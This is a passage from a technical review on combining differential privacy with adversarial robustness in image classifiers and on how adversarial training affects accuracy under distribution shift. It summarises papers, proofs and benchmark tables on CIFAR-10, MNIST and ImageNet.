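Learning rate alone had a large effect on robustness, so anyone who tuned only for clean accuracy would wrongly conclude that private training destroys it. Raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased the private model's clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut its robust accuracy at 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. The ordinary model's robust accuracy also fell, from 79.6% to 41.8%, as the learning rate rose from 1/16 to 2, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

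To explain how private training could improve robustness, Bu and Zhang used the two-class model of Xu and colleagues, in which one class is more spread out than the other. In ordinary training, the wide class's larger gradients keep the boundary farther from it. Very tight clipping gives every example's gradient the same size, so the boundary moves towards the wide class, as it does in adversarial training. They proved that, under a condition on the spreads and the radius, any threshold between the ordinary optimum and the robust one is more robust than the ordinary optimum. The analysis trains only the threshold, and it ignores the noise when arguing that private training moves the threshold in this direction. The benefit therefore comes from clipping, which can also be used without privacy.

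The private model's 15-point lead at 4/255 may partly reflect how the two models were tuned. At 2/255, the radius used for tuning, its lead was about one point, and its clean accuracy was almost five points lower. The ordinary model had no clipping to tune, and its robust accuracy was nearly as high at the lowest learning rate tried. A lower rate, or clipping without noise, might have helped it at larger radii.

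The attack results on CIFAR-10 are also odd. Three multi-step attacks all left the private model with exactly 68.85% accuracy at 4/255, and single-step FGSM left it with 69.7%. Extra steps normally lower a deep network's accuracy much more than this. They would make little difference if the attacks changed the features entering the linear classifier instead of the pixels, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment which they changed. Until someone checks, these figures shouldn't be compared with the usual robust accuracies for CIFAR-10.

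Results for networks with more trainable layers are mixed. Bu and Zhang tuned small networks for clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them at 4/255. Under PGD, the private network (ε = 2) had 69.7% accuracy and the ordinary one had 64.4%. The private network's lead grew under AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, a stronger attack, with 67.1% against 53.4%. On MNIST at 16/255, the ordinary network did better, with 82.1% against 77.7%.

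On CelebA smile recognition, PGD attacks at 2/255 reduced pretrained ResNet-18s to about 1% accuracy, whether or not they were fine-tuned with differential privacy. Under l2 attacks of radius 0.25, the ordinary network kept 66% accuracy, while the private ones kept between 46% and 57%.

### A theory for two-layer networks

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analysed a small convolutional network that separates two classes. Each input has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, in either a common or a rare form, and the other contains random noise. DP-SGD trains the first layer, and the second layer stays fixed.

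They proved that, with high probability, the average loss under attack is at most a bound on the clean loss plus a term of order

$$\Big[\frac{TC}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n}{m}+\sqrt d\,\sigma_0\Big]\,\bar\zeta\,d^{\,1-1/p}$$

T is the number of training steps, m the number of neurons per class, d the size of a patch and ζ̄ the attacker's radius in the l_p norm. σ_n is the standard deviation of the privacy noise, and σ_0 is that of the initial weights. The first part grows with T because each clipped gradient can lengthen the weights by a fixed amount. Longer weights let the same perturbation change the output more. The second part grows with √T because random steps partly cancel.

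Training four times as long doubles the second part if the noise stays fixed. But a fixed privacy budget requires the noise variance to grow in proportion to T, so σ_n also doubles and the second part quadruples.

An upper bound shows only that the loss can't exceed a certain value. If the bound rises from 5 to 10, the actual loss could still fall from 3 to 2. The bound therefore identifies a way noise could cause fragility but doesn't prove that it does. Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the expected clean loss, which rises with privacy noise. Loss under attack is never below clean loss, so the same lower bound applies to it. This shows that noise reduces accuracy, but not that it makes the model any weaker against attacks beyond that. The upper bound also omits the learning rate, which the theory only requires to be small, although it mattered greatly in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

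In their simulations, loss under attack rose with privacy noise for some classes and groups. They also tested real images at ε = 3, shrinking MNIST digits by adding a background border. As the border grew, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 95% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97% to 86%. The theory predicts a decline, but a network trained without differential privacy might also be easier to fool when the digits are small, and the experiment didn't include one.

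### What survives a matched comparison

Tests with stronger attacks contradict the claim that large clipping thresholds make private models robust, at least for the MNIST networks that seemed to support it. There is good evidence that combining heavy noise with a large threshold makes a network fragile, because the effect also appears under an attack that uses no gradients. This finding applies to small MNIST networks at particular settings, not to private training in general. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) also found in *Augment then Smooth* that standard DP-SGD gives weak certified robustness, which is why they and others train for privacy and robustness together.

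In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the private model is no longer less robust than the ordinary one when both are tuned for robustness, though the doubts about the attack still apply. There is less evidence that private training makes a model more robust. The Fashion-MNIST result held under a stronger gradient attack, but nobody tuned the ordinary network for robustness or tried a gradient-free attack.

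Bu and Zhang trained an ordinary and a differentially private CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples. Against l-infinity attacks, the ordinary one had 83.1% accuracy at 4/255 and 67.0% at 8/255, compared with 75.6% and 53.6% for the private one. Against l2 attacks of radius 0.5, the two were almost equal, at 71.2% and 70.5%. Private training therefore seems to make adversarially trained classifiers somewhat less robust, by an amount that depends on the attack.

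## Can one model be both differentially private and adversarially robust?

A model can be both differentially private and adversarially robust, because DP-SGD can train on adversarial examples without weakening its privacy guarantee. But the combination usually lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, small networks trained from scratch lose a lot of accuracy, while classifiers built on features pretrained on public data lose much less.

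### Why adversarial examples need not cost privacy

As Cresswell (2025) noted in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, adversarial training can increase the influence of individual records on a model. DP-SGD caps that influence by clipping each record's gradient to length C before adding noise. Adversarial training changes only the image that the gradient comes from:

$$x_i'=A(x_i,y_i,\theta_t),\qquad u_i=\mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,x_i',y_i)\big)$$

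Here A is the attack, x_i and y_i are one record's image and label, and θ_t are the current weights. Clipping keeps the norm of u_i at or below C, whatever perturbation the attack finds, so adding or removing the record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. This is the same bound as in ordinary DP-SGD, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee.

The current weights depend on every record, but they come from earlier private steps, whose cost the privacy accounting already includes.

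Bu, Li and Zhao built DP-Adv (2021) on this idea. It replaces each image in a batch with one adversarial example and otherwise runs DP-SGD. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) disputed its privacy guarantee, arguing that a non-private optimiser creates the adversarial examples and that one record produces many different examples during training.

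Neither objection seems to undermine the guarantee. The adversarial examples never leave the training program, and they affect the weights only through clipped gradients. Ordinary DP-SGD also uses each record many times, and its accounting adds up the privacy loss.

The guarantee also limits membership attacks that perturb images, which worked well against ordinary robust models.

### Where the argument fails

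The argument fails if one record can change another record's gradient. Suppose a program computes a single perturbation that fools the network on a whole batch and adds it to every image. Removing one record changes the perturbation and therefore every other gradient in the batch. After clipping, each of those gradients can change by up to 2C, so the sum over a batch of 256 can change by as much as 511C. Noise chosen for a change of C would be far too small.

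Class weights computed from the training data, as in DAFA, create the same problem unless developers compute them privately. Batch normalisation also creates it, because it rescales each image's features using averages over the batch. Developers can instead normalise each image separately or freeze the averages of a pretrained network.

Training on several copies of each image is safe only if the program treats them as one record. If it clips the gradients of an original and four perturbed copies separately, their sum can have a length of 5C, and the same guarantee requires five times as much noise. Wu and colleagues average the gradients first and clip once:

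$$u_i=\mathrm{clip}_C\Big(\frac{g_0+g_1+\dots+g_K}{K+1}\Big)$$

Here g_0 is the gradient on the record's original image, and g_1 to g_K are the gradients on its K copies. The copies can be random or adversarial, and the loss can include a penalty like the one in TRADES, which compares versions of the same image. The record's total influence is still at most C.

### Compute, memory and noise

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a batch of 256, storing all the gradients takes about 11 gigabytes, compared with 44 megabytes for the average. Some newer software avoids storing them all. Generating adversarial examples adds more computation, as in any adversarial training.

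Privacy also limits how long a network can train, because every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Developers may have to stop before the network converges. Wu and colleagues point out that unconverged networks tend to have large gradients at test images, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. Xu and Chen also argue that the noise added for privacy can make networks more fragile.

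### Adversarial training with DP-SGD

Thakkar and colleagues tested DP-Adv with a four-layer network. All radii in the table are l-infinity radii on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget ε | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attack radius | 0.25 | 0.15 | 8/255 |
| DP-SGD, clean | 94.7 | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| Adversarial training, clean / attacked | 99.1 / 94.6 | 85.7 / 76.7 | 66.0 / 33.7 |
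| DP-Adv, clean / attacked | 94.7 / 73.2 | 72.5 / 47.0 | 43.1 / 24.4 |

On CIFAR-10, DP-Adv's lower robust accuracy comes from its lower clean accuracy. Among the images that each model labelled correctly without an attack, DP-Adv still got 57% right under attack, compared with 51% for adversarial training alone. On the other two datasets, DP-Adv was less robust by this measure. On MNIST, the share still labelled correctly under attack fell from 95% to 77%.

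They also ran a membership inference attack that applies a threshold to the model's confidence. Against the CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training alone, the attack became steadily more accurate and, after 100 epochs, did better than against an undefended network. Against DP-Adv and plain DP-SGD, its accuracy stayed near 50%. This is weak evidence of privacy, because LiRA might find exposed records that a single threshold misses. The formal guarantee is also much looser than the measured result, since ε = 3 allows an attack accuracy of up to about 95% on equal numbers of members and non-members.

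Thakkar and colleagues examined the worry about many adversarial versions of one record by running the attack separately on each class, and found that its accuracy was 50% to 52%. But each class contains different people's records, so this doesn't test the worry directly, and the clipping argument is a better response to it.

Pretraining on public images makes models trained for both privacy and robustness much more accurate. In Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment, private adversarial training of a linear classifier on pretrained features gave 90.5% clean accuracy at ε = 2. Relaxing the privacy budget to ε = 8 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 53.6% to 57.8%, closing only about a third of the gap to the non-private classifier. Clipping may therefore lower robust accuracy as well as noise does, but testing this would require adversarially training a classifier with clipping and no noise.

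Against l2 attacks of radius 1, adversarial training raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 33.3% to 39.7% but lowered the private one's from 46.3% to 38.6%. The earlier doubts about what these attacks changed apply here too. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, so it does not protect anyone whose photograph was in the pretraining data.

### Do the two goals make each other harder?

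Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied logistic regression on two classes that a straight boundary can separate with margin γ. With attacks of l2 radius c and gradient noise of standard deviation ν, they bounded the expected loss under attack after t steps by

$$A_t\Big[\Big(\frac{\ln t}{\gamma-c}\Big)^2+(1+c)^2+d\nu^2\Big]+B_t+\eta\,d\,\nu^2$$

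Here d is the number of input features, η is the learning rate, and A_t and B_t shrink towards zero as training continues. The attack reduces the usable margin from γ to γ − c, which slows learning. The noise adds a final term that does not shrink during training and is larger when d is larger.

In their ten-feature example, with η = 0.1 and ν = 0.25, that last term is only 0.06. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it would be 19. The bound would then be uninformative, because a classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69.

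Hayes and colleagues concluded that private training makes the gap between robust and ordinary loss larger when there are more features. The formula gives little support for this. Only one term, A_t dν², combines the noise with the attack radius, and A_t gets smaller as c grows. The bound mostly adds the two difficulties. Also, the difference between two upper bounds may not match the difference between the actual losses.

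Their experiments are more persuasive. A three-layer network on MNIST had 99.0% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 99.2% after adversarial training at radius 0.3. With a privacy budget of ε = 3.8, the accuracies were 96.1% and 94.4%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only when training was also private. It also improved robust accuracy less in private networks, and this difference was larger on CIFAR-10 (with ε = 8) than on MNIST. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels, as the theory requires, but they are also harder to classify for other reasons.

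One possible cause is the shape of the loss. For logistic regression, Hayes and colleagues calculated that the loss curves more sharply at the best solution when the attack radius is larger or the weights are smaller. Clipping tends to keep the weights small. Across 2,500 classifiers trained on MNIST without noise, smaller attack radii and looser clipping gave flatter solutions and better test accuracy. Noise tends to make the weights larger, which should flatten the loss according to the same formula. But in another 2,500 classifiers trained with differential privacy, stricter privacy made the loss sharper, so the formula doesn't account for all the effects of noise.

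### How randomised smoothing certifies a prediction

Attacks can only show that a model fails. Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation within some l2 radius changes a prediction. The program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the prediction can't change within

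$$r=\frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/s and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount, and the formula gives the distance at which the two values become equal. If s is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, the certified radius is 0.64.

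The program has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so it uses a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B, and the certificate holds with high probability. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Smoothing happens after training and doesn't use the training data again, so it doesn't weaken the model's privacy guarantee.

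### PixelDP does not protect training records

PixelDP, a certified defence from 2019, uses the mathematics of differential privacy for a different purpose. It treats a test image as the database and its pixels as the records. At prediction time, noise in the image or an early layer limits how much a small pixel change can alter the model's average scores. If f_k is the average score of class k, then for every permitted change α,

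$$f_k(x)\le e^{\varepsilon}f_k(x+\alpha)+\delta$$

Such a change can divide the top class's score by about e^ε and multiply any other score by e^ε. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, give the resulting check. A prediction of class k is safe if

$$f_k(x)>e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}f_i(x)+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$$

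With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass because the right-hand side is 0.57, which is below 0.8. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fail because the right-hand side is 0.84, which is above 0.7.

PixelDP doesn't limit what the weights reveal about the training data, so a model could memorise every training image and still give valid certificates. Phan and colleagues say explicitly that PixelDP doesn't protect training data, and Bu and Zhang also distinguish privacy per pixel from privacy per record.

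The terminology can still be confusing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) has "differentially private" in its subtitle, but it is about certified predictions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reverses PixelDP's reasoning by using certified robustness to protect the image someone submits to a model, again not a training record.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended PixelDP to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. The method adds noise just after the layer that encodes the patches. With Laplace noise, accuracy fell to chance even at the lowest setting, because a limit on that layer's sensitivity, inherited from convolutional networks, had shrunk the signal to about 4% of the noise. A less conservative limit left the signal at 2.4 times the noise and made training work again. Yan and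 colleagues call this kind of robustness certificate and training-data privacy "orthogonal and compatible".

Differential privacy for training records directly limits the harm from data poisoning, because no single record can change the model much, even one that an attacker has tampered with. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this property to certify that models trained with DP-SGD are robust to poisoned data. It also combines randomness in training and at test time to certify robustness to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test image.

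### StoBatch

StoBatch, a method by Phan and colleagues, is meant to use the same noise for privacy and certification. It adds Laplace noise to the training images once, divides them into fixed batches that don't overlap, and adds more noise in the first hidden layer. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, learns the first layer's features. StoBatch creates adversarial examples from the noisy images, using the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. Phan and colleagues argue that, because later steps use only noisy data, the privacy loss doesn't build up over training. At test time, the noise in the input and hidden layer supports a combined version of the PixelDP check.

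The privacy budget may not mean the same thing as in DP-SGD. For the noisy images, the stated budget is the reciprocal of the noise scale. Under the standard formula for Laplace noise, this protects against pixel changes whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Replacing a whole CIFAR-10 image, with values between −1 and 1, can change it by a total of 6,144. The budget therefore seems to cover small pixel changes, not whole records.

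### DP-CERT

Wu and colleagues' simpler method, DP-CERT, trains on each image and several noisy copies, and clips their average gradient once. At test time, it uses randomised smoothing. The copies can contain Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations against the smoothed classifier. Other versions penalise differences between outputs on the original and the copies, or reward larger certified radii.

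The table gives certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.25, with smoothing noise of 0.25. The private models have ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. The CIFAR-10 model is a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and its clean accuracy is measured without smoothing.

| Training (%) | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Certified, MNIST | Certified, Fashion-MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 83.6 | 55.5 | 9.5 |
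| DP-SGD | 89.7 | 88.3 | 53.2 | 3.3 |
| DP-CERT, Gaussian copies | 87.6 | 95.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 87.9 | 96.0 | 75.9 | 44.3 |

DP-CERT gained far more certified accuracy than it lost in clean accuracy. But the first two models weren't trained on noisy images, so smoothing was bound to work badly for them. The comparison also lacks a non-private model trained on noisy images, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduces certified accuracy.

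Adversarial copies gave no consistent benefit. On CIFAR-10, they helped by 2.5 points at this noise level but did 3.6 points worse than Gaussian copies when the noise was 0.5. Yan and colleagues found that adversarial training improved certified accuracy, but their training wasn't private. Wu and colleagues recommend using a few Gaussian copies, because they take less compute than adversarial ones and adding more barely changed the results.

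Their measurements on MNIST may explain why the copies help. After plain DP-SGD, some test images had very large gradients, perhaps because clipping reduces the influence of hard training examples and the network never learns them well. Fewer test images had such large gradients after DP-CERT.

Wu and colleagues also report up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of TransDenoiser, the strongest of the earlier methods they compared against, which included StoBatch. They copied the earlier methods' results from another paper, and the networks differed, so the improvement may not come entirely from the training method.

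### What can be compared?

The table brings together the main results for models trained to be both private and robust.

| Method and dataset | Network | ε | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Radius | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Adv, MNIST | Trained from scratch | 1 | 94.7 | 73.2, attacked | l-infinity, 0.25 | Much larger radius than DP-CERT |
| DP-Adv, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 3 | 43.1 | 24.4, attacked | l-infinity, 8/255 | No pretraining |
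| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | Linear layer on pretrained features | 2 | 90.5 | 53.6, attacked | l-infinity, 8/255 | Pretraining, and doubts about the attack |
| Hayes and colleagues, MNIST | Trained from scratch | 3.8 | 94.4 | Shown only as a curve | l-infinity, 0.3 | No exact robust accuracy |
| StoBatch | With autoencoder | Different accounting | – | – | Several norms | Budget may not cover whole records |
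| DP-CERT, MNIST | Trained from scratch | 3 | 98.1 | 95.7, certified | l2, 0.25 | Certified, small radius |
| DP-CERT, CIFAR-10 | Pretrained transformer | 3 | 87.6 | 41.8, certified | l2, 0.25 | Certified, small radius, pretraining |

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit. The radii also differ greatly. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 0.25 guarantees protection only up to an l-infinity radius of about 1.15/255.

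The reported accuracies under attack may also be too high. Bu and Zhang, as well as Hayes and colleagues, tested their adversarially trained private models with PGD. The noise added for privacy can mask the gradients PGD relies on, which weakens the attack. AutoAttack would be a better test.

Developers who don't need a formal privacy guarantee could use Luo and Li's DeMem instead of DP-SGD.

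## Does adversarial training help or hurt when the test data differ from the training data?

The effect depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Adversarial training often helps with images corrupted by noise or blur, but it can hurt when a corruption changes brightness or contrast. On newly collected photographs of the same kinds of objects, robust models have shown no clear advantage. When a spurious feature such as the background stops matching the label, models trained against l2 attacks usually lose more accuracy than standard models. Results for l-infinity training are mixed.

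### Higher accuracy or a smaller drop?

A robust model can lose less accuracy than a standard model when the data change and still be less accurate. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept on shifted images. They separated artificial shifts, such as noise, blur and compression, from natural ones, such as bad weather or sketches of the objects. One of the four models in their table, a ResNet-50 labelled "Adv-Smooth", appears to be adversarially trained, and the other three are standard.

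| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Share kept, artificial shifts (%) | Share kept, natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 47.1 | 42.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| ResNet-50, Adv-Smooth | 44.3 | 64.7 | 38.8 |
| ResNet, "Subsample" | 36.7 | 25.9 | 27.3 |

The Adv-Smooth model kept the largest share of its accuracy on artificial shifts, but it was less accurate on them than the ResNet-34. It kept 65% of its original 44% accuracy, or about 29%, while the ResNet-34 kept 47% of its 73%, or about 35%. The ResNet-34 is therefore the better choice of the two for blurred or noisy images.

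Among the standard models, those with lower clean accuracy also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under shift. Researchers therefore compare a robust model with standard models of similar clean accuracy, and call any extra accuracy under shift "effective robustness". Adv-Smooth did well by this measure on both kinds of shift, but it is only one model, and its architecture differs from AlexNet's.

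### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. When Croce and colleagues tested the RobustBench models on it, the robust models tended to be significantly more accurate than the standard one, especially those trained against l2 attacks, even though robust models are usually less accurate on clean images.

The gain didn't appear on ImageNet. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared standard and adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-C, which applies similar corruptions. Every model kept roughly the same share of its clean accuracy, so the robust models, which had lower clean accuracy, also classified fewer corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on ImageNet, which may explain the difference.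 At a radius of 8/255, it reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 54.5%.

### Why noise and fog may have opposite effects

An average over many corruptions can hide gains on some and losses on others. One explanation for these differences is based on the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are patterns that change slowly across the image, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are patterns that change from pixel to pixel, such as the texture of fur.

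The fine patterns in photographs are usually faint, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by 8 levels can often erase or reverse them. Adversarial training therefore pushes a network to rely on broader, stronger patterns, which noise and blur damage less. If independent noise changes each pixel value by about 20 levels, the average over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels changes by only about 2.5 levels, because most of the noise cancels out. Blurring an image by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces a checkerboard pattern of plus and minus 9 levels to plus and minus 1 but barely changes a gradual slope, so a network that already ignored the checkerboard loses little.

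Adversarial training can hurt when a corruption lowers contrast. Suppose the edge of an object is a step of 60 brightness levels, and the corruption shrinks all differences to a fifth of their size, leaving a step of 12. During adversarial training, an attacker can create a false step of 16 levels by raising one side by 8 and lowering the other by 8, so the network learns to rely less on steps that small. Standard training doesn't discourage a network from using the faint edge. Fog also shrinks the differences between pixels, and it adds a smooth, bright layer that may be much stronger than any perturbation in training.

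This reasoning predicts that robust models should do better than standard models on noise and blur but worse on fog and low contrast. It is only a rough guide, because noise also contains low frequencies, and a network's response also depends on its architecture and training data.

### Handwritten digits

The results on handwritten digits partly fit this explanation. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) tested adversarial and certified training on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST digits. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack, like the verifiable defences in the privacy experiments. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained without the corrupted images.

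For each corruption, they divided the accuracy on corrupted digits by the accuracy on clean ones. They report that certified training improved this ratio over standard training on every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training didn't improve it either. Brightening is a low-frequency change because it shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

The failure on brightness may have another cause. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can resist perturbations of 0.3 by treating every pixel below 0.3 as black. This rule would stop working if the background were brightened past 0.3.

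Frequency doesn't explain all of the results. Certified training did better than adversarial training when the corruption replaced each digit with its outline, but adversarial training did better when the corruption added a stripe. Mao and colleagues say that certified training can greatly help or significantly hurt, depending on the corruption, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that brightness was the only exception. Networks with higher certified accuracy didn't consistently keep more of their accuracy on corrupted digits, and raising the training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 usually made little difference.

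On MNIST, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is nearly the same as corrupted accuracy, because every method had at least 98% clean accuracy. The reported results on CIFAR-10-C are consistent, but there the ratio can be misleading. Certified networks trained at 8/255 had clean accuracies between 48% and 54%, compared with 79% for PGD training and 91% for standard training. A certified network that kept all of its accuracy on corrupted images would therefore do no better on them than a standard network that kept 60% of its accuracy.

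### Do weaker attacks and mixed training help?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Two remedies are to train on both clean and adversarial images, and to weaken the attack, as friendly adversarial training does. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both remedies on corrupted images, along with a new method that trains separate copies of a network for different tasks.

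The double version of their method, Generalist-D, usually trains one copy on clean images and the other on l-infinity adversarial examples. The triple version, Generalist-T, adds a third copy that trains against l2 attacks. Throughout training, the program averages the copies' weights and keeps a running average of the result:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\sum_a\gamma_a\theta_a$$

Here θ_a are the weights of one copy, γ_a is its share of the mixture, and θ_g are the weights of the final network. The copies train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the program replaces each copy's weights with θ_g every five epochs, and the copies then specialise again. The final network is no larger than an ordinary one, but training updates two or three networks instead of one.

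The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18. The corrupted images are from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, and AutoAttack uses an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, corrupted (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.3 | 75.2 | 44.4 | 60.1 | 41.4 |
| Clean and adversarial images | 87.3 | 75.2 | 40.1 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
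| Weaker attacks | 87.7 | 75.9 | 43.1 | 61.7 | 45.5 |
| Generalist-D, clean and l-infinity | 89.1 | 77.7 | 46.1 | 63.0 | 48.5 |
| Generalist-T | 88.0 | 77.8 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 49.1 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing clean and adversarial images raised clean accuracy by 3 points but reduced robust accuracy by 4 and didn't improve accuracy on corrupted images. Generalist-T gained 2.6 points on corrupted images and 3.7 on clean ones, so PGD training still kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, Generalist-T gained nearly 8 points on corrupted images and less than 3 on clean ones, so higher clean accuracy alone can't easily explain the gain on corrupted images.

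Part of the gain may come from the method's built-in weight averaging. The comparison also has no standard model, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped, and it doesn't separate noise from fog. Some of the other figures are odd. With the larger network, MSD, a method that trains against several norms at once, reached 49% on CIFAR-10-C and 86% on a related set of gradually changing images. With the smaller network, it reached about 46% and 48%. The large gap between the networks on only one of the datasets may point to a problem in the evaluation.

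### Newly collected images

A test set can also differ because its images are newly collected, as in CIFAR-10.1, or come partly from another source, as in CINIC-10. Croce and colleagues found that RobustBench models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean accuracy on both sets.

This correlation doesn't show that robustness caused the higher accuracy. The more robust models in the collection often had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 too, partly because many of them used extra data. Croce and colleagues highlighted robust models' significant improvement over the standard one on CIFAR-10-C, not on these two datasets. They say their conclusions agree qualitatively with a 2020 study by Taori's team, which tested many ImageNet models, some of them adversarially trained, under several kinds of shift.

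Accuracy on new images doesn't measure robustness on them, so Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the shifted images. They found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on its variants. Models that are more robust on CIFAR-10 therefore tend to be more robust on the variants too, but the correlation doesn't measure how much robustness each model loses. If three models had robust accuracies of 45%, 50% and 55% on the original images and 25%, 30% and 35% on the new ones, the correlation would be perfect even though each had lost 20 percentage points.

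### Why an attack can make spurious features useful

In many photographs, the background helps predict the label. Boats are usually on water, so a network can learn to use the water to recognise them and then misclassify a boat in a car park. The boat's shape is a core feature, which defines the class, while the water is a spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues showed why adversarial training can encourage a model to use spurious features. When a model uses spurious features as well as core ones, the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them instead of using all of it on the core features.

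Suppose a model takes a weighted sum of one core and one spurious feature, each worth +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. It predicts the first class when the total is positive. For an example of the first class, the total is always 1 without an attack, and the table shows how far an attack with a budget of 0.6 can lower it. In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large, so it needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same amount.

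| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | l1 attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 (feature three times as large) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Using both features halves the damage from an l1 attack and reduces the damage from an l2 attack by almost a third. It doesn't help against an l-infinity attack when the features are equally large, because that attack can change every feature by the full 0.6 at once. It does help when the spurious feature is larger, because the same change then affects it less.

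The protection has a drawback when the spurious feature has the wrong sign in the test data. The model that uses both features then gets a total of zero and can't tell the classes apart, while the model that uses only the core feature still classifies correctly.

Moayeri and colleagues analysed this for linear regression on Gaussian data, where the true answer depends only on core features. They proved that the expected loss under attack is

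$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the expected squared error without an attack, ε is the attacker's budget, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ is about 0.36. The last term, ‖θ‖_q, is the most that an attack with a budget of 1 can change the prediction. It is the largest weight for an l1 attack, the l2 norm of the weights for an l2 attack, and the sum of their absolute values for an l-infinity attack. Spreading weight over more features reduces the largest weight and the l2 norm, but not necessarily the sum of absolute values.

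They then solved the problem numerically with two core and three spurious features. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with the attacker's budget. Under l-infinity attacks, it rose only after they made the spurious features larger. In a version with l1 attacks and a large budget, all features had about the same weight, so if 6 of 10 features were spurious, they had 60% of the squared weights. When they changed how the spurious features related to the core ones, models that used both kinds lost more accuracy than models that used only core features.

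The theory's baseline, the best model with unlimited data and no attack, ignores spurious features completely, whereas real networks with standard training already use backgrounds. The theory also puts core and spurious features in separate parts of the input, which fits backgrounds better than colours that cover the object itself.

### Do robust ImageNet models rely more on backgrounds?

To test the theory on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues compared standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models with 20 adversarially trained ones, using five l2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five l-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

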